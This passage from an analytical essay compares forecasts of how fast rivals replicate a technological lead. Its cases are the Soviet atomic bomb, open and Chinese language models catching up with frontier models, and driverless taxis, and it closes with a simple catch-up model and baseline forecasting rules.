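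The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant made the most accurate forecast. In September 1944 they told Secretary of War Henry Stimson that a nation with good scientific resources could reach the current American position in three or four years. The United States had just started its first large plutonium reactor, and the Soviet Union started its own in June 1948, three years and eight months later.

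People with the most secret information tended to make the longest estimates. Unlike most scientists, Groves knew that the Americans and their allies controlled 97% of the world's known uranium. The Soviets were short of uranium, and Gordin writes that this slowed their project significantly. But people had barely looked for uranium before the war, so the known supply was a poor guide to how much a determined state could find.

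CIA analysts made the same mistake, despite having evidence to the contrary. In early 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported shipments of 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use in such quantities outside nuclear work, and 30 tons was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts set the report aside because prewar geological surveys showed too little uranium ore in the Soviet Union. By then the Soviets were mining deposits in the Urals that the analysts had no direct evidence of.

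In a June 1947 report, CIA analysts assumed that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, like the one the Americans first ran in December 1942. The Americans had gone from that reactor to a bomb test in 31 months, so the analysts gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test. But the first Soviet reactor had already started on 25 December 1946. Adding the American interval to that date gives early August 1949, about three weeks before the actual test. The forecast was late because the analysts underestimated how far the Soviets had already got, though they were nearly right about how long the remaining work would take once a reactor was running.

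The CIA's forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb did not improve with more analysis. Its first estimate, in October 1946, was 1950 to 1953, and later reports moved towards 1953. Steury found that none of the roughly 80 estimates the responsible office wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the subject. The National Security Archive attributes this to the office's preoccupation with broader Soviet intentions.

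### How much espionage explains

Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project supplied a great deal of information, and the first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium design. The forecasters did not explicitly allow for espionage. The historian David Holloway concludes in *Stalin and the Bomb* that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies. Espionage therefore saved roughly one and a half to three years.

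On that estimate, espionage explains most or all of the error made by the physicists Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who had all forecast 1951. It explains only part of the CIA's error and very little of Groves's. Espionage could not have saved the Soviets much more time, because their main delays were in obtaining uranium and building industrial plants, and stolen designs could not replace that work.

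The Soviet Union first tested an atomic bomb just over four years after the United States did. That was a short lag for such a hard physical project, but the Manhattan Project had itself taken only three and a half years, and Gordin notes that no country has since built a bomb faster. The Soviet Union was no faster than the United States, even though it had spies, German scientists and the knowledge that a bomb was possible. A forecaster in August 1945 who assumed that the Soviets would take as long as the Americans would have predicted a test in early 1949, about six months too early.

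The Soviet Union surprised the Americans again with its hydrogen bomb. It tested a thermonuclear weapon in August 1953, nine months after the first American test, as the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes. That device was much weaker than the American one and had a different design. The Soviets first tested a two-stage bomb like the American one in November 1955. The lag was nine months if the 1953 device counts as a replication, or three years if only a two-stage bomb does.

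The bomb shows that rivals don't always take decades to replicate a physical project. It is weaker evidence about driverless taxis, because a test explosion is a demonstration that has to work only once, at a chosen place and time, and observers know the result within seconds.

### Money and secrecy as barriers to copying text models

In June 2023 an investor in Delhi asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, whether an Indian team with $10 million could build a serious language model. Altman said it was hopeless to compete with OpenAI on training such models, but that they should try anyway. Eighteen months later, DeepSeek reported that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, which matched GPT-4o, had cost $5.6 million.

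That figure leaves out experiments, salaries and chip purchases, so DeepSeek was not the kind of team the question described. Nobody has matched the frontier on $10 million in total, so Altman's remark was correct about teams with that budget, but it was a bad guide to how soon better-funded rivals would catch up.

A Google researcher erred in the opposite direction in a leaked memo, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in May 2023. The researcher argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage and that open models would eventually overtake them. *Leaked Google document* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the central evidence, a chart in which GPT-4 graded chatbots' answers. ChatGPT scored 100% and Google's Bard 93%. The open model Vicuna-13B scored 92% three weeks after the release of LLaMA, the model it was based on.

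The chart badly understated the gap. Llama-2-70B, a larger and newer open model, scored about half as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo on the composite that Cloutier and colleagues later built. In May 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style, which people rated highly, but gained little ability outside the copied tasks. The memo also recommended small models and updates costing about $100 over expensive training from scratch, yet Moonshot needed a model with 2.8 trillion parameters to come close to the frontier. Open models stayed close behind closed ones, as the memo suggested, but had not overtaken them by December 2026.

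Ben Cottier, who wrote the GPT-3 study for Rethink Priorities, made the most careful forecasts of this period. He was 70% confident that the leading developers would publish less, and they did. OpenAI, for example, did not disclose GPT-4's size or architecture. But replication times became shorter over the following years, so anyone who foresaw the secrecy and expected it to slow rivals down would have been wrong.

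Cottier also thought it more likely than not that the supply of open models near the frontier would shrink substantially after five years, because the leaders would be out of reach or releasing such models would seem too risky. That forecast can be checked from late 2027. In later comments, Cottier expected that by 2030 only states, big technology companies and heavily funded laboratories could afford the best new models. He was quite uncertain, though, and thought it plausible that even the biggest developers would be unwilling to spend $100 million on computing for a final training run by then. An estimate in Stanford's AI Index put Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December 2023, at about $191 million, so spending passed that level years before 2030.

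Cottier first counted OPT-175B as a replication of GPT-3 because it scored about 2% below GPT-3 on average across 14 benchmarks, just inside the limit he had set. He later said he would probably no longer count it. In that case the strict replication lag for GPT-3 was longer than 23 months, and a forecast of two years would change from right to wrong only because OPT-175B had been reclassified.

### Estimates of China's present gap

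In spring 2024, several well-informed people said China was years behind the United States in AI. Joe Tsai, the chairman of Alibaba, said two years, and Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said two or three. That May, DeepSeek-V2 reached the level of GPT-4, which was 14 months old, and by December DeepSeek had also matched GPT-4o. Schmidt's estimate was too long whether he meant the age of the American models China had already matched or the time China would need to match the newest ones. Tsai had no obvious reason to make Chinese companies look weak, so national pride or the wish to reassure Americans can't fully explain why the estimates were so long.

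Two years later, estimates were closer to the measurements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* cites Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 only ten weeks later as an example of how quickly an American lead can shrink.

Kimi K3 does not disprove Amodei's forecast, though. Its strong results were mostly in programming and agent tasks, and it did much worse in cybersecurity. The measured cyber lag of four to seven months overlaps with the low end of his range. The tests used to measure that lag covered many ordinary cyber tasks, while his forecast was about the most dangerous ones, where the lag may well be longer.

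### The gap that was due to close on 3 December 2026

Dborin started from a chart circulating on Twitter that tracked the backward-looking gap between open-weight and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. The gap had been shrinking since summer 2024, and a line of best fit reached zero around 3 December 2026.

He did not believe the forecast himself. When he repeated the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, the average gap stayed almost flat at just under five months. The gap had fallen from 15 months to one or two on the coding index but had risen moderately on most other tests. If one of 18 gaps falls by about 13 months, the average stays flat if the other 17 rise by about three-quarters of a month each. The headline trend therefore came largely from coding, which has a large weight in the index.

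The line looked plausible for a few weeks because Kimi K3 came within 1.6 months of the American frontier on that index in July. But newer American models soon overtook it, and Epoch AI's tests that autumn showed lags of about six to seven months. The best open-weight models were still months behind on 3 December.

There is also a theoretical reason to doubt a straight line here. In the model by Gan described earlier, a follower makes progress a by its own research and closes a share δ of the gap each month by learning from the leader. If the leader advances at speed s, the gap stops shrinking when the two speeds are equal. The lag in months is then

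lag = (1 − a/s) / δ

This is above zero whenever the follower's own research is slower than the leader's. The follower has less left to copy as it gets closer to the leader.

As an invented example, suppose that the follower's research rate, a, is a fifth of the leader's, s, and that the copying rate, δ, is 0.16 per month, so the lag settles at five months. A follower that begins 15 months behind will be 10 months behind after about four months. A straight line through those two points reaches zero after 13 months, but the lag in this example is still more than six months at that point. The lag can reach zero only if the follower does research as fast as the leader, however fast it copies. The shape of this curve is a reason to be suspicious of any forecast that extends a shrinking gap to zero.

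Extrapolating from Cloutier and colleagues' finding that catch-up time has halved with each era carries a similar risk. If it halves again, the lag in the next era would be about two and a half months. Other data show little shortening since o1, so this forecast would be useful to check.

### Demonstrations mistaken for services

Ford promised in August 2016 to put taxis without steering wheels or pedals into service in 2021, and General Motors promised in November 2017 that Cruise would launch in dense cities in 2019. Both companies had driverless demonstrations within about a year of their deadlines, but neither ever achieved a dependable service. Ford's partner Argo was running cars without drivers for employees by May 2022, about five months late. Cruise ran a car with nobody in the driver's seat in San Francisco in December 2020, one year late, and offered public rides two years late.

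Elon Musk's forecasts fit the same explanation. In April 2019 he told investors that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla already had hundreds of thousands of cars with cameras and could show one driving itself on a chosen route, so it seemed that only a software update was missing. In November 2026 the company had 1,507 vehicles registered for the service in Texas. As the years passed, Musk kept predicting that robotaxis were only a short time away. Gordin found that forecasters of the Soviet bomb did the same, predicting in 1945 that it was five years away and still predicting five years in 1949.

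Most of these promises are not forecasts of replication. In 2019 nobody had a public driverless service, so Musk was predicting a first achievement by his own company. These promises show that developers underestimated the work between a demonstration and a service, but not that followers need longer than the leader to do it. The two robotaxi forecasts in the table that concern catching up had opposite results. Musk said in July 2025 that Tesla would probably serve half the American population by the end of that year, which it did not. Xpeng promised trials in 2026 and began them in November, but its aim was modest and the date was only about a year away.

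Sceptics made the reverse mistake, expecting progress to take longer than it did. The roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions in January 2018 and has scored them every year since. He expected a limited driverless taxi service in the early 2020s, which was about right. He thought a service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points in a major American city would come no earlier than 2032, but Waymo opened one to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024. Brooks has objected that remote staff still help the cars, and his prediction may still prove correct if a service counts only when it needs no such help. He also predicted that dexterous robot hands would become generally available between 2030 and 2040, which nobody can score yet.

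In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do a list of tasks, and at least one median forecast was too early and another too late. The forecast for folding laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker was about six years. Laundry robots now succeed on many garments, but no published result clearly shows one keeping up with a shop worker. The forecast for a two-legged robot beating the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometre city race was about 12 years, but the robot that won the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026 averaged just under 12 minutes per 5 kilometres, faster than any person has run that distance.

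The researchers may have thought laundry was easy because people find it easy, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. The race was also a demonstration on a known course, while the laundry question set a standard closer to paid work. One pair of tasks isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Holson, who thought home robots were 15 years away, also underestimated how soon robots would succeed in demonstrations. They beat his household challenges within months.

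The confusion is not limited to machines, since the Google memo treated a good score for chat answers as evidence of general ability.

### Who was making the forecast

Much of the apparent difference between text and machines may come from who made the forecasts. Groves, the CIA and Schmidt were on the leading side and overestimated how long a rival would take, perhaps because leaders know every obstacle they had to overcome. Ford, General Motors and Musk underestimated how long their own projects would take, perhaps because a company promoting its own project has investors to persuade.

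In the table, nearly all forecasts about rivals concern the bomb or language models, and nearly all companies' forecasts about themselves concern cars. The data therefore can't show whether people overestimate lags for text and underestimate them for machines, or simply overestimate rivals' lags and underestimate their own. A fair test would need Waymo's forecasts of its rivals' progress and DeepSeek's forecasts of its own.

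Organisations' interests affected the bomb forecasts too. The new US Air Force, which would deliver nuclear weapons, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected it later. Gordin notes that both could find data to support their views.

### Simple rules to beat

A forecast is useful only if it does better than a rule anyone could apply. For language models, the simplest rule is that a new model will take as long to match as the last one that was matched. In May 2024 an open model had just matched GPT-4 after 14 months, so the rule would have predicted 14 months for GPT-4o, but DeepSeek took seven. The rule would have predicted 14 months again for o1-preview that September, and DeepSeek took four. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, released in late 2025, it would have predicted four months, and rivals took five and six months respectively.

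The rule was off by seven, ten, one and two months, or five on average. It did poorly in 2024, though still better than Schmidt's estimate for the same model, and has done well since. Guessing six months every time would have been off by only one month on average, but nobody could have known in 2024 that six was the right number. Since 2025, a forecast of about six months has been hard to beat. A forecast of zero months or two years for the next model would need a specific reason, such as a block on distillation or a leader that stops releasing its best models.

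Forecasting driverless taxis requires a different rule, because their lags range from 16 months to more than five years. Mansfield's study, published decades before driverless taxis existed, found that imitators took about 70% as long as innovators. Waymo took nearly 12 years, so a rival should take about eight from the start of its own project. The six rivals that reached a first driverless ride took between six and a half and 11 years, and the rule's estimate is off by about one year on average. The rule predicts early 1948 for the Soviet atomic bomb, which is about a year and a half too early but closer than most of the expert forecasts.

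This rule has two limits. A forecaster could have used it for taxis only after October 2020, when Waymo's total was known, and would have needed each rival's starting date. It also predicts only when a rival will succeed, not whether it will, and several of Waymo's rivals gave up. Forecasts about weapons have the same gap. Gilli and Gilli expected China to struggle to match the F-22, but this can't be settled until outsiders can judge the J-20 properly. For physical systems, a useful forecast therefore needs a date and a probability that the rival gives up first, and none of the taxi or bomb forecasts in the table included that probability.
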